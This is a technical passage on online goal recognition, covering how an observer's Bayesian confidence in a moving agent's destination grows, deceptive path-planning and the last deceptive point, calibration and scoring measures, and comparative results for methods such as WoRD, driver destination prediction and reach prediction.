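Three of the four moves lower the posterior of A, and the walker has a 56% chance of making one of them. Yet averaged over walkers heading for A, the posterior rises from 33% to 47%, because going left raises it so much. Averaged over walkers with all three goals, it stays at 33%, because an observer who expected to become more confident in A should already be more confident.

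Bengio and colleagues also show that, for any fraction δ, the probability that the posterior of the true goal ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. In the three-goal example, if the walker is heading for A, the posterior of A has at most a 10% chance of ever dropping below 3.3%. The same limit applies from any later point, with the posterior at that point as the new prior.

This provides a check on the observer's model. In an example from Masters and Sardina, an agent zigzags across a grid with three possible goals. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β = 1, the probability of the first goal is 97% at one point, 0.08% at the next and 99.5% two points later. If that goal were the true one and the model were right, the chance of such a fall would be less than one in a thousand. The probabilities of the other two goals also fall in ways that would have less than a 1% chance under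 the same assumptions. The model therefore probably doesn't describe the agent's behavior, and with a wrong model the probability of the true goal can fall even on average.

The observer may not end up nearly certain of the goal. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 100% as independent observations of the same kind accumulate, provided no two theories make identical predictions. But a walk is short, its steps depend on where the person is, and two goals may share most of the route.

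### What makes confidence grow faster or slower

One rival close to the true goal can slow the growth of confidence more than many distant ones. If C is replaced with a candidate next to A, at (−3,4), up and left are good moves for both until the walker reaches A's column. After four of the six moves, the posterior of A is just under 50%, compared with 91% when the third candidate was C. On arrival at A it is 72%, compared with 96%, because the walker might still be going one step further, and the observer can rule that out only by seeing them stop.

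Distant rivals mostly lower the initial confidence in A. With 100 equally likely candidates, A starts at 1%. If each of the 99 rivals were as easy to tell from A as B is at the start, A would need about ten average steps to reach 95%, instead of the four it needs with a single rival.

The tests of *WoRD* include a version of this comparison in a simulated world with two goals. Adding two irrelevant candidates, away from the paths to the original goals, lowered top-1 accuracy from 93% to 82% and the mean probability of the top guess from 91% to 63%. Adding four more lowered these figures only to 75% and 60%. A perfect observer would soon rule out candidates that lie off the path, so some of the loss probably comes from the method's approximations.

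Layout affected accuracy more than an extra goal did in the same researchers' other simulations. Going from three goals to four, with one obstacle in the middle, lowered *WoRD*'s top-1 accuracy by about 2 points. Keeping four goals but scattering four obstacles, so that agents had to pass two forks in turn, lowered it by another 4 points. The layout change also reduced accuracy more than the extra goal did for all five methods they compared with *WoRD*. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the four goals were closer together than the three.

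A short walk may not provide enough evidence to overcome a strong prior. In the two-goal example, if B has a prior of 99%, the posterior of A is only 59% when the walker reaches A.

The rationality parameter β affects every step. With two goals, the expected gain from the first step is 0.23 when β is 0.5, 0.76 when it is 1 and 1.93 when it is 2. In the three-goal example, a higher β makes the early fall deeper as well as the later rise steeper:

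| β | Posterior of A after up, up | After the first left | After the second left | On arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

These expected gains assume that the walker is as consistent as β implies, so an observer can't get justified confidence sooner just by choosing a higher β. In Ramírez and Geffner's formula, β changes the probabilities of the goals but never their order. In the looping example from Masters and Sardina, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases the leading goal's probability before the first loop from 42% to 97%.

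Sensor noise slows the inference because it makes people with different goals look more alike. Suppose a faulty camera records a random direction for one move in five, chosen at random. An observer who knows this should raise confidence in A to only 80% after the first recorded move left, instead of 88%, and the expected gain per step drops from 0.76 to 0.43. According to *WoRD*, a recogniser that keeps a single bell curve for each goal can settle on whichever goal fits the first noisy readings slightly better, and then fail to recover.

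Finally, the same moves can reveal the goal early or late depending on their order. With two possible goals, if a walker makes both left moves first, confidence in A rises to 88% after one step and 98% after two, a third of the way through the walk. If the walker goes up four times before turning left, confidence in A stays at 50% for two thirds of the walk. If C is also a possible goal, confidence in A on this second route falls to 11% by the time the walker reaches C. All these routes are equally short, so a walker who wants to be understood can turn left first without walking farther. This is a simple case of *legible motion*.

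### Where the true goal takes the lead

In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina asked how long someone can keep an observer from identifying their destination. They call a step truthful if it leaves the true goal more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. The *last deceptive point* is the last place on the path where the true goal isn't the single most probable goal. A path can have one even if the walker isn't trying to deceive anyone. In the three-goal example, this point is (0,2), just before the walker turns left.

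Masters and Sardina compare paths of different lengths by how much closer to the goal the person has come, ignoring detours. Walking in circles may delay the last deceptive point, but it doesn't bring the person any closer to the goal. *Optimizing a Model-Agnostic Measure of Graph Counterdeceptiveness via Reattachment* (2023) defines the last deceptive point in a road network as the junction farthest from the start at which at least two targets remain reachable. This definition uses no model of the observer.

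Masters and Sardina also found that each goal has a *radius of maximum probability*, a distance within which that goal must be the most probable. This applies to their simplest formula, which ranks goals by Δ₂, the remaining distance to the goal minus the distance to it from the start.

Let d(s,g) be the shortest distance from the start to goal g, and consider a rival g′. On the shortest route between the two goals there is a tipping point where both have the same Δ₂. If this point is r away from g, it is d(g,g′) − r away from g′, so

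r − d(s,g) = d(g,g′) − r − d(s,g′)

r = [d(s,g) + d(g,g′) − d(s,g′)] / 2

With several rivals, the radius is the smallest r. If all the goals have equal priors, the last deceptive point can't lie inside it.

Masters and Sardina give an example with goals 8 and 11 units from the start and 9 units from each other. The radius is 3 units for the nearer goal and 6 for the farther one, so in both cases the person can get 5 units closer to their goal before its lead is guaranteed. With two goals, this distance is always the same for both, because subtracting the radius from the length of the trip gives [d(s,g) + d(s,g′) − d(g,g′)] / 2 for either one. In a corridor that forks, it is the length of the corridor before the fork. In the example, though, 5 units is 63% of the way to the nearer goal and only 45% of the way to the farther one. A related measure, *worst-case distinctiveness*, is the farthest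 anyone can travel in a particular layout without revealing their goal.

The radius can shrink to zero. On the three-goal grid, C lies on a shortest route to A, so an observer who sees someone approaching C can't rule out A. If two goals lie in opposite directions, the radius of each extends back to the start, and the first step is enough to tell them apart. Unequal priors enlarge some radii and shrink others, and a goal with a high enough prior is the most probable before the person has moved.

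The guarantee covers only points inside the radius, and a goal often takes the lead earlier. In the two-goal example, A has a radius of 2 but takes the lead 3 moves away. The guarantee also doesn't apply to observers who multiply step probabilities. For someone who walks straight up to C, all three goals tie under Δ₂ at that point, while the step method gives C a probability of 77%.

To see how early the true goal leads in practice, Masters and Sardina generated 50 shortest paths on two video-game maps, each with the true goal and three others. They checked each path at several points on the way to the radius:

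| Share of the path to the radius covered | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths where the true goal was not yet the sole leader | 78% | 68% | 40% | 32% | 22% | 12% |

The first figure is about what random guessing among four goals would give. By halfway to the radius, the true goal led on 60% of the paths, although with four candidates a goal can lead with a probability just above 25%. Masters and Sardina also computed the shortest paths on which the true goal never led before the radius. These averaged only about 15% longer than the shortest paths overall.

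## How is the growth of confidence measured, and when is the confidence justified?

Masters and Sardina's table shows how often the true goal ranks first, but not how confident the observer is or whether that confidence is justified. Other measures show these, but they can give conflicting results for the same observer.

### Scoring one walk

In the three-goal example, the walker moves up twice, left twice, then up twice to reach A. The last two columns of this table show scores for the observer's probabilities after each move, and lower scores are better.

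| Share of moves seen | Posterior of A | Top guess | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | tie | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 17% | 0.28 | C | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| 33% | 0.22 | C | 1.53 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.59 | A | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 67% | 0.91 | A | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 83% | 0.94 | A | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.96 | A | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The second column is the confidence curve for this walk. To get a curve for many walks, researchers usually take the posterior of the true goal after fixed shares of each walk, such as a quarter, a half and three quarters, and average the values at each point across walks. They can also measure top-1 accuracy at a fixed share or average it over all the moments of a walk. For this walk, that average is four out of six, or 67%.

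*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the true goal's posterior:

log loss = −ln P(g* | x)

The log loss is 0 if the observer is certain of the true goal, 0.69 if the posterior on that goal is 50%, 4.6 if it is 1%, and infinite if the observer has ruled the goal out. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, describe the usual way to train a program to classify unfinished sequences as minimising the log loss summed over every prefix. For this walk, the sum is 3.53.

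The *Brier score* uses the probabilities of all the goals. In the form given in *Calibration in Context* (2026), it is

Brier score = Σ (P(g | x) − [1 if g is the true goal, otherwise 0])²

After two moves, the score is (0.22 − 1)² + 0.22² + 0.57² = 0.98. The score can't exceed 2, so one walk with a confident but wrong prediction affects the average less than it does with log loss.

After two moves, both of the observer's scores are worse than those of someone who ignores the moves and gives each goal a probability of one third. The observer has still made no mistake, because most people who start with two moves up are going to C, and this walker happened not to be. Averaged over everyone who starts that way, the observer's Brier score is 0.59, which is better than the 0.67 from ignoring the moves. A bad score on one walk is therefore weak evidence that an observer's confidence was unjustified.

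Log loss and the Brier score are both *strictly proper*: an observer gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The average posterior of the true goal doesn't have this property. After two moves up, an observer who gives the correct probabilities (22%, 22% and 57%) gives the true goal 41% on average. An observer who puts 100% on C gives it 57% on average, because C is the true goal 57% of the time. Exaggeration raises the confidence curve, so a higher curve doesn't prove that the observer is better.

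### When the top guess stops changing

*Convergence* is the point after which the top guess stays correct. In *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, Vered, Kaminka and Biham count it from the end of the trajectory, so higher is better. In their example, a program and a person each watch the same 10 observations of an object moving in 3D, with six possible goals. The program's top guess stays correct from the sixth observation, which gives a convergence of 40%, while the person's stays correct from the fifth, which gives 50%. In the walk above, A becomes the top guess at the third of six moves and remains so, so convergence is also 50%.

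A recogniser that never settles on the true goal scores 0%, and so does one that identifies it only at the last observation. A single late error also removes the credit for a long run of correct inferences before it.

Vered and colleagues also plot the rank of the true goal at each observation and measure the area under the line. They divide this area by the area for a recogniser that always ranks the true goal last, and subtract the result from one. In their example, the person converged earlier, but the program did better on this measure. After two observations, the program ranked the true goal second out of six, while the person ranked it fourth. Scores are hard to compare across problems with different numbers of goals. Even a perfect recogniser scores 83% with six goals and 67% with three if the area is measured down to a rank of zero.

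### Is the confidence deserved?

Suppose two goals are equally common. Halfway through every walk, an observer assigns 95% probability to its top guess, but the guess is right on only 80% of walks, whichever goal it names. The average Brier score is 0.365. If the observer had assigned 80% to the same guesses, the score would have been 0.32, with the same top-1 accuracy.

*Calibration in Context* splits the average score into three parts:

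average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

In the example, 0.365 = 0.045 (miscalibration) − 0.18 (discrimination) + 0.5 (uncertainty). Uncertainty is the score an observer would get by always giving each goal a probability equal to its overall frequency. Discrimination is how far below that the score would fall if the observer's probabilities were corrected to match the results. Miscalibration is the amount added to the score by giving 95% when 80% was right. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes the same split, which comes from weather forecasting.

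*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. For example, an observer who gives both goals 50% on every walk has no miscalibration, but the forecasts don't discriminate between the goals. A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration, since strong discrimination can make up for some miscalibration.

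Calibration can also be checked quickly without a scoring rule. If an observer is well calibrated, the average probability of its top guess equals its top-1 accuracy. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) includes results for two methods that were underconfident by this measure. In a test where a simulated taxi had three possible goals, Ramírez and Geffner's method ranked the true goal first in every problem halfway through the trajectories, but gave it an average probability of only 0.36, barely above the one-third that a uniform distribution would give. In another test, with blocks that spell words, a different method's top guess was right 96% of the time at the three-quarter point, but the true goal's average probability was 0.45. The same paper warns that high top-1 accuracy may not mean that the posterior is suitably calibrated.

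Calibration can change during a walk. If an observer's 80% guesses are right 60% of the time early on and 100% of the time later, the two errors can cancel when a researcher pools all the moments. Checking calibration separately at each fraction of the trajectory observed is safer. All the moments in one walk share the same true goal, so a hundred moments from one walk provide much less evidence about calibration than one moment from each of a hundred walks.

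Another test is whether the observer's probability for a goal stays the same, on average, from one step to the next. A calibrated observer's probability does, as in the three-goal example, when the average includes people pursuing each of the possible goals. Maystre and colleagues trained text classifiers to satisfy this condition, which made predictions on four standard datasets more accurate for both unfinished and complete texts.

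*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses a consequence of this condition that Augenblick and Rabin turned into a statistical test. *Movement* is the sum of squared changes in a goal's probability p, and *uncertainty* is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian observer with the right model, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The first move of the two-goal example illustrates this. Half of the walkers bound for the two goals go up or down, which leaves the probability of A at 50%. The other half go left or right, which changes it to 88% or 12%. The average squared change in this probability is 0.07, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to an average of 0.18.

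If movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average, the observer is overreacting. In Masters and Sardina's zigzag example, where the first goal's probability collapses and then recovers, movement is at least 1.4 while uncertainty falls by only 0.02. A researcher needs many walks to test for overreaction, but doesn't need to know where anyone was going. The walks must be a fair sample, with each goal occurring about as often as its prior implies.

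### How a confidence curve can mislead

An observer can't know what share of a trajectory they have seen until the person arrives, which is why Vered and colleagues call their comparison a post-hoc analysis. A curve may show that confidence usually reaches 90% by the halfway point, but a robot watching a person can't wait for that point because it doesn't know when it will come.

Information about the end can also leak into the test. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (2021) argues that almost all research on classifying unfinished recordings has this flaw. The standard datasets rescale each recording using its own average and spread, which can't be calculated until the recording is complete. The paper predicts that accuracy would fall sharply on live data. *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024) found that methods ranked about the same with and without the rescaling,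 so the leak may matter less for choosing a method than for predicting how well it will work in practice. Trajectory tests can have a similar leak if a researcher resamples every walk to 100 evenly spaced points, because the spacing reveals how long the walk will be.

How much of a trajectory has been completed depends on whether it is measured by time or by distance. Suppose a pedestrian walks 10 metres to a kerb in 10 seconds, waits 30 seconds for the light, and walks another 30 metres in 30 seconds. When they step off the kerb, they have covered 25% of the distance but used 57% of the time. If that step reveals their goal, the confidence curve rises earlier when plotted against the share of distance than against the share of time. Averages over time also include 30 seconds of predictions from the wait, when the observer may have learned nothing.

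Averaging can make sudden jumps look like gradual growth. Smith and Ell (2015) show this in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* with 50 simulated people learning a rule for sorting objects. Each learner jumps from about 50% accuracy to nearly 100%, but at a different time, so the average curve rises gradually even though no individual's does. Averaging confidence across walkers can hide sudden jumps in the same way if the walkers turn towards their goals at different points.

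The standard deviation across trajectories can show whether an average posterior hides large differences in confidence. In one test with 20 possible goals, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* reports that sequential inverse plan search gave the true goal an average posterior of 0.80 halfway through, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Probabilities that average 0.80 can vary that much only if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. So the method was almost certain of the true goal on about four trajectories in five and had practically ruled it out on the rest, rather than being about 80% confident on each.

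Smith and Ell address this problem by lining up the individual curves at the jump before averaging them. This introduces another bias, because the researcher defines the jump as the point where performance becomes high and stays high, so performance just before it must be low. They simulated the size of this bias and found almost none in their data on human learners, whose accuracy really did jump by about 41 percentage points. A researcher who lines up confidence curves at the moment they pass 90% would need to check for the same bias.

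Averaging the paths themselves causes a related problem. In some psychology experiments, people answer a question by moving a computer mouse to one of two boxes. If the average path swings towards the wrong box, researchers take this as a sign of competition between the two answers. *Pushing forward in embodied cognition* objects that the swing may come from a small subset of trials.

The accuracy of random guessing depends on the number of candidate goals. In *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, Vered and Kaminka (2017) tested a recogniser with 10 possible goals in a 3D space, then added nine more close to the existing ones. One version discards goals when the agent turns away from them, and replans only when a new observation might change which goal ranks first. It ranked the true goal first 40% of the time with 10 goals and 26% with 19, while random guessing would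 give 10% and 5%. Accuracy fell, but it went from four times the chance level to almost five times. Neither change can be attributed to the number of goals alone, because the new goals were also harder to tell from the old ones.

### WoRD: keeping several goals open

Anschel and Keren designed *WoRD* for trajectories that stay ambiguous for a long time, such as those of vehicles on the shared arc of a roundabout. It uses a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples, in this case recorded trajectories. After training, the model can turn a random scribble into a plausible trajectory by removing noise in 100 small steps. It also receives the coordinates of a goal, so it can produce trajectories to any candidate goal on the list.

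At the first observation, WoRD runs this process separately for each candidate goal. When a new observation arrives, it takes the latest trajectory for each goal, adds back a fifth of the noise steps, and removes the noise again, which is faster than starting over. At every step, it nudges the trajectory towards the positions observed so far. If a robot has gone left round an obstacle, a trajectory to a goal on the right has to bend back awkwardly to fit.

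WoRD then measures how far each finished trajectory lies from the observed positions. With z for the observed positions and τ for a generated trajectory, the likelihood of a goal is

P(z | g) ≈ average of exp(−Σ distance(zₜ, τₜ)²)

The distances are in units of sensor noise, and the average is over 50 trajectories per goal. Bayes' rule with equal priors turns these likelihoods into a posterior.

This only approximates the likelihood. WoRD pulls its trajectories towards the observed path, so even an implausible goal may seem to explain that path fairly well. An exact calculation would average over trajectories that the model generates without using the observations, or correct for this pull.

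Anschel and Keren compared WoRD with five other methods:

- A simple rule uses only distance and heading.
- The Online Waypoint Recognizer (OWR) tracks the agent with a separate filter for each goal, using a hand-written model of movement and a single bell curve.
- A particle filter replaces the bell curve with a cloud of samples.
- A recurrent classifier, a neural network that reads the positions in order, outputs a probability for each goal directly.
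- The Reverse Diffuser uses WoRD's trained model but starts from pure noise at each update and compares the trajectories with the observations only after generating them.

The simulated tests used a wheeled robot in 10-by-10-metre worlds with round obstacles. The real data were recordings of vehicles at three German roundabouts and pedestrians at four intersections. For each test, Anschel and Keren trained the methods on the other locations. They found the candidate goals by grouping the places where recorded trajectories ended, so a new site would still require some recordings or a manual list of its exits.

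Besides top-1 accuracy and the Brier score, they used two measures of serious mistakes. The *confident-and-wrong rate* is the share of moments at which a wrong goal has a probability of at least 0.92. The other measure, CVaR, takes the 10% of moments at which the true goal has the lowest posterior and averages the posterior over them, so higher is better. These are the results for the simple task with three goals and for the roundabouts:

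| Method | Three goals: top-1 | Brier | Confident and wrong | Roundabouts: top-1 | Brier | Confident and wrong | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 64.2% | 0.41 | 19.8% | 32.8% | 0.63 | 44.6% | 0.02 |
| OWR | 81.4% | 0.17 | 11.4% | 53.1% | 0.42 | 29.8% | 0.06 |
| Particle filter | 74.8% | 0.19 | 14.2% | 62.7% | 0.31 | 24.7% | 0.14 |
| Recurrent classifier | 88.4% | 0.12 | 24.7% | 63.4% | 0.32 | 48.4% | 0.05 |
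| Reverse Diffuser | 84.3% | 0.14 | 7.0% | 64.9% | 0.27 | 22.4% | 0.18 |
| WoRD | 84.6% | 0.13 | 4.6% | 71.3% | 0.22 | 14.1% | 0.34 |

On the simple task, the recurrent classifier has the highest top-1 accuracy but is confidently wrong more than five times as often as WoRD. WoRD is best on all four measures for both roundabouts and pedestrians. Its top-1 accuracy for pedestrians is 65.7%, compared with 57.1% for the classifier.

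These figures can't all be right, at least as Anschel and Keren define them. On the simple task, the classifier's top guess is wrong at 11.6% of moments, so it can't be confidently wrong at 24.7% of them. By the same reasoning, the rate at the roundabouts can't exceed 36.6%, but the published rate is 48.4%. WoRD's figures also conflict. If a wrong goal has a probability of at least 0.92 at 14.1% of moments, the true goal has at most 0.08 at those moments. CVaR then can't be higher than 0.08, but the published value is 0.34. Perhaps the measures cover different sets of moments.

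Top-1 accuracy and the Brier score don't conflict, so they are a safer basis for comparison. WoRD still does better on both at the roundabouts, but on the simple task the classifier is slightly ahead or level.

Anschel and Keren blame the classifier's overconfidence on training with cross-entropy (log loss). This is doubtful, because log loss is strictly proper. A classifier that minimised it over enough unfinished trajectories would learn to divide its probability among the exits while the vehicle was still on the shared arc. Too little training data, or the change to an unfamiliar location, seems a more likely cause.

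An observer who never commits to a goal also scores well on the two tail measures. With four candidates, giving each one 25% at every moment yields a confident-and-wrong rate of 0 and a CVaR of 0.25, which is better than every method except WoRD at the roundabouts. The confident-and-wrong rate counts 0.92 confidence in a wrong goal the same as 0.999, and doesn't count 0.91 at all. Neither measure shows whether the errors came early or late, or whether they were spread over many walks or concentrated in a few.

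Even a calibrated observer will sometimes be confidently wrong, because someone may behave exactly like a person with a different goal until the last moment. But when such an observer gives a goal a probability of 92% or more, it is wrong at most 8% of the time, so its confident-and-wrong rate should average no more than 8%. WoRD's published rates are 14.1% for vehicles and 17.0% for pedestrians. If those rates are correct, WoRD is overconfident in real traffic, although Anschel and Keren describe its posterior as calibrated.

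In 200 simulated runs, the true goal was removed from the list of candidates, leaving three wrong ones. OWR ended with full confidence in a wrong goal every time. WoRD assigned a wrong goal a probability of at least 90% in only 3% of runs, compared with 38% for the particle filter. However, the average probability of WoRD's top guess was still 80%.

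## How early do systems identify the goal in practice?

### Driving

A system can avoid leaving out the true goal by treating every location as a candidate. In 2006, Krumm and Horvitz divided the Seattle area into 1,600 squares, each one kilometre across, and estimated the probability that a driver's trip would end in each square. Their data came from 169 volunteers, who kept GPS receivers on their dashboards for about two weeks and made 7,335 trips, lasting 14 minutes on average.

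The prior starts from the squares where the same driver's earlier trips ended. A new driver has only a few known destinations, and a square with a prior of zero can never become the top guess. Krumm and Horvitz therefore moved some of the probability to squares within 10 km of the known destinations, because the places people drive to tend to cluster. They moved some more to types of land where trips often end, such as commercial districts and low-density housing. Both amounts shrink as the system records more days of driving.

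Once the trip begins, the main evidence is how efficiently the driver is approaching each square:

efficiency(g) = [T(start→g) − T(current point→g)] / time since the start

T is the driving time according to a route planner. After 10 minutes of driving, a square that was 20 minutes away at the start and is now 12 minutes away has an efficiency of 0.8. One that was 15 minutes away and is now 14 minutes away has an efficiency of 0.1, so it is probably not the destination. The numerator is Masters and Sardina's Δ₂ with the sign reversed and driving time as the cost. Krumm and Horvitz used half of the trips to measure how efficiently people drive towards their real destinations. They also used a national travel survey to lower the probability of squares that would take unusually long to reach.

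They tested the system on the other 3,667 trips by measuring the distance from the most probable square to the true destination. These are the median errors halfway through the trip:

| What the system uses | Median error |
|---|---|
| Destinations from earlier days, ignoring the current trip | about 5 km |
| Destinations from earlier days and the current trip | about 3 km |
| Destinations from all the driver's other trips, including later ones, and the current trip | about 2 km |

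When the system has all the driver's other trips, its median error starts at about 3 km and falls to about 1 km at the end. It doesn't reach zero because the system can't tell when the trip is about to end. For a driver in their first two weeks, the later trips haven't happened yet, so 3 km is the more realistic error at the halfway point. With the fuller history, the error is about that size at the start, so knowing where a driver usually goes helped roughly as much as watching half of the trip.

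Much of the later research uses taxi data because large sets of recorded taxi trips are public. *Destination Prediction Based on Partial Trajectory Data* (2020) describes one with 1.7 million trips by 442 taxis in Porto. A taxi's past trips are weak evidence of where its next passenger is going, so these systems must rely more on the current trip and on where people in the city generally go.

*TraveL* (2026) trains a neural network to summarise the road segments travelled so far, then uses linear regression to predict the destination's latitude and longitude from that summary. After three quarters of the path, the mean error was 0.67 km in Porto and 1.69 km in Tokyo, compared with 0.75 km and 1.76 km for the best earlier model. The error fell steadily as the observed share of the path rose from 50% to 87.5%.

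An error of 0.67 km is less impressive than it looks next to the Seattle figures, because most of the path is already over by then. After three quarters of a 4 km trip, a car has only 1 km left by road, so guessing that it will stop where it is gives an error of at most 1 km. *TraveL* compares its method with other learned models but not with this guess. It also reports mean errors, which a few very bad predictions can raise a lot, while the Seattle errors are medians.

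A predicted point can also leave out some of what the system has inferred. *TransGTE* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes a probability for each square of a city and predicts the probability-weighted average of the squares' locations. If a passenger is equally likely to be going to a station or to an airport 10 km away, the predicted destination is halfway between them, where the passenger almost certainly isn't going. The system has narrowed the trip down to two places, but its error will be 5 km either way. On taxi trips in Porto, Chengdu, Shenzhen and San Francisco, *TransGTE* reduced the mean error by 3% to 6% compared with the best earlier models.

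Some tests of destination prediction reveal little about how early a system can identify the goal. *TrajMamba* (2025) hides only the last five recorded points of each trip. In the Porto taxi data, which has one point every 15 seconds, that would be little more than the last minute.

### Reaching

The maximum-entropy method described earlier learns its costs by making the recorded paths as probable as possible. Gaurav and Ziebart argue that this is the wrong objective for inferring goals. Bayes' rule would give the right posteriors if the model of movement were perfect, but a model fitted to limited data has errors, and small errors in the likelihoods can produce large errors in the posterior.

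Let θ stand for the weights that determine the cost of a path, such as the penalty for each metre or each sharp movement. The usual training chooses θ to maximise

Σ log P(path | true goal)

while Gaurav and Ziebart maximise

Σ log P(true goal | prefix)

The model's training objective is the log loss with its sign reversed, and log loss is also one of the scores researchers use to evaluate the model.

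To improve θ, they need the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the objective. Let φ count the features of a path, such as its length. For each candidate goal, define

D(g) = φ(prefix) + E[φ(current point→g)] − E[φ(start→g)]

The first two terms are the features of the whole journey to g, given how it began. The last term is what a journey to g would contain on average. D(g) therefore measures how much of a detour the prefix is for someone going to g. The gradient is

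∇ log P(g* | prefix) = Σ P(g | prefix) · D(g) − D(g*)

where g* is the true goal and the sum runs over all the candidates. Training raises the weight of a feature if the prefix is a bigger detour for the candidates on average than for the true goal.

In the two-goal grid after up, up, left, suppose the number of moves is the only feature and we consider only the shortest routes. Then D(A) is 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 and D(B) is 3 + 5 − 6 = 2. With a cost of 1 per move, the posteriors are 88% for A and 12% for B. If the walker is going to A, the gradient is 0.88 × 0 + 0.12 × 2 − 0 = 0.24, which is positive, so training raises that cost and the two wasted moves count more heavily against B. The gradient approaches zero as the posterior of A approaches 100%. The usual training gradient has no term for rival goals, because it compares the recorded path only with other paths to the same goal.

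The new objective can have several local maxima, so training may not find the best weights. Gaurav and Ziebart started training from zeros, from random values and from the weights learned by the usual training, and ended up with very similar weights each time.

Their main test used 1,080 recorded reaches by 18 people. Ten balls hung from the ceiling, five on each side of a robot. Each person stood in front of a camera and moved an arm, and the robot's arm copied the movement to reach one of the balls. Each reach had five candidate goals. Gaurav and Ziebart compared the two kinds of training with a rule that always picks the ball nearest to the robot's hand:

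| Share of the reach seen | Nearest ball | Trained on paths | Trained on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 40% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 64.3% | 92.8% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 64.3% to 92.8% at the 60% point may come from only four reaches. Gaurav and Ziebart don't give the size of the test set, but every figure in the table except 58.6% is a multiple of one fourteenth, allowing for rounding (64.3% is 9/14 and 92.8% is 13/14). This suggests that the test set contained only 14 reaches. If so, the improvement at the 40% point comes from a single reach. Even if the new training corrected four errors at the 60% point and introduced none, two equally good methods would differ by at least that much by chance one time in eight.

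The 58.6% accuracy, the one figure that doesn't fit, may be a misprint. For every other accuracy below 100% in this test, the published recall (another measure of success) is half the accuracy. The recall beside 58.6% is 39.3%, which is half of 78.6% (11/14). If the accuracy was 78.6%, picking the nearest ball did better at that point than the model trained on paths.

Log loss gives somewhat better evidence than a count of right guesses. The model trained on goals had about the same log loss halfway through the reach as the other model had 70% of the way through. Both measures presumably use the same test reaches, so this isn't independent confirmation.

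Both models also use what Gaurav and Ziebart call a distance prior, which favours balls near the hand's current position. It changes as the hand moves, so it isn't a prior in the usual sense. It probably helps near the end of a reach and hurts near the beginning, when the hand may be closer to a ball other than the target.

They repeated the comparison on CAD-120, a collection of 120 depth-camera videos of daily activities, which they cut into short movements such as reaching, pouring and opening. With 60% of the movement seen, accuracy was 84.1% after training on paths and 90.1% after training on goals. However, the two methods may have been tested on different sets of movements. The accuracies for training on paths are consistent with a test set of 63 movements, while most of those for training on goals are consistent with a test set of 22.

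### Walking

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated people walking to 24 places, four for each of six purposes such as eating, studying and exercising. Each walker has their own preferences and may wrongly believe some places are closed. On each walk, they choose a purpose, then a place they believe is open, and take one of the shortest routes there, with some randomness.

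One observer in the test models this movement almost correctly. It multiplies Boltzmann-rational probabilities for each step, whereas the simulator chooses a whole route at once. It sets its prior by counting where the same walker went on ten earlier walks.

Another observer is a neural network that learns from 2,040 simulated walks. It reads the same kind of history, estimates the walker's preferences and beliefs, and combines these estimates with the current prefix to predict the goal. A simpler network sees only the current prefix. Doering and colleagues measured top-1 accuracy on 480 new walks:

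| Share of the path seen | Nearly correct movement model | Network with history | Network without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.2% | 31.7% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 34.8% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 60% | 38.1% | 40.6% | 30.2% |
| 90% | 67.7% | 58.5% | 51.5% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 55.6% | 44.4% |

Even with a nearly correct model of movement, the observer identifies the goal on only about a third of walks by the halfway point. Random guessing would be right 4.2% of the time, and always naming the place the walker had chosen most often would be right 12.3% of the time. Much of the gain in accuracy comes in the last tenth of the path.

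Doering and colleagues attribute the network's advantage over an observer that nearly has the true movement model to the network's better prior. Around the middle of a walk, several destinations may still lie ahead, and an observer with a good estimate of the walker's preferences can use it to choose between them. The other observer's estimate is crude because it relies on counts of the walker's past destinations. If it adds one to each count, the usual way to avoid priors of zero, a place chosen on three of the ten earlier walks gets a prior of 4/34, or 12%, and a place never chosen gets 3%. The network can learn more general patterns, for example that someone who has been to two gyms is more likely to go to a third. During training it also receives the simulated walkers' true preferences to imitate.

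A further test supports this explanation. Removing the network's estimate of preferences made it less accurate however much of the path it had seen, especially early on. Removing its estimate of beliefs made almost no difference. Later in the walk, the movement itself provides strong evidence, and the observer with the better movement model becomes the more accurate one.

The network's lead is small, though, at about seven walks out of 480 at the halfway point. For walkers who were not in the training data, the observer with the movement model was right 40.4% of the time halfway through, and the network 36.1%. The network did about as well as before, but the other observer improved, perhaps because the new walkers had more predictable habits. Guessing their most frequent destination was right 15.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% before.

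The network's results also depend on details of training. In the main results, it did better than a similar network that predicts the goal without explicitly estimating preferences and beliefs. But when Doering and colleagues retrained both from five random starting points, the other network was more accurate, at 25.3% against 19.6%.

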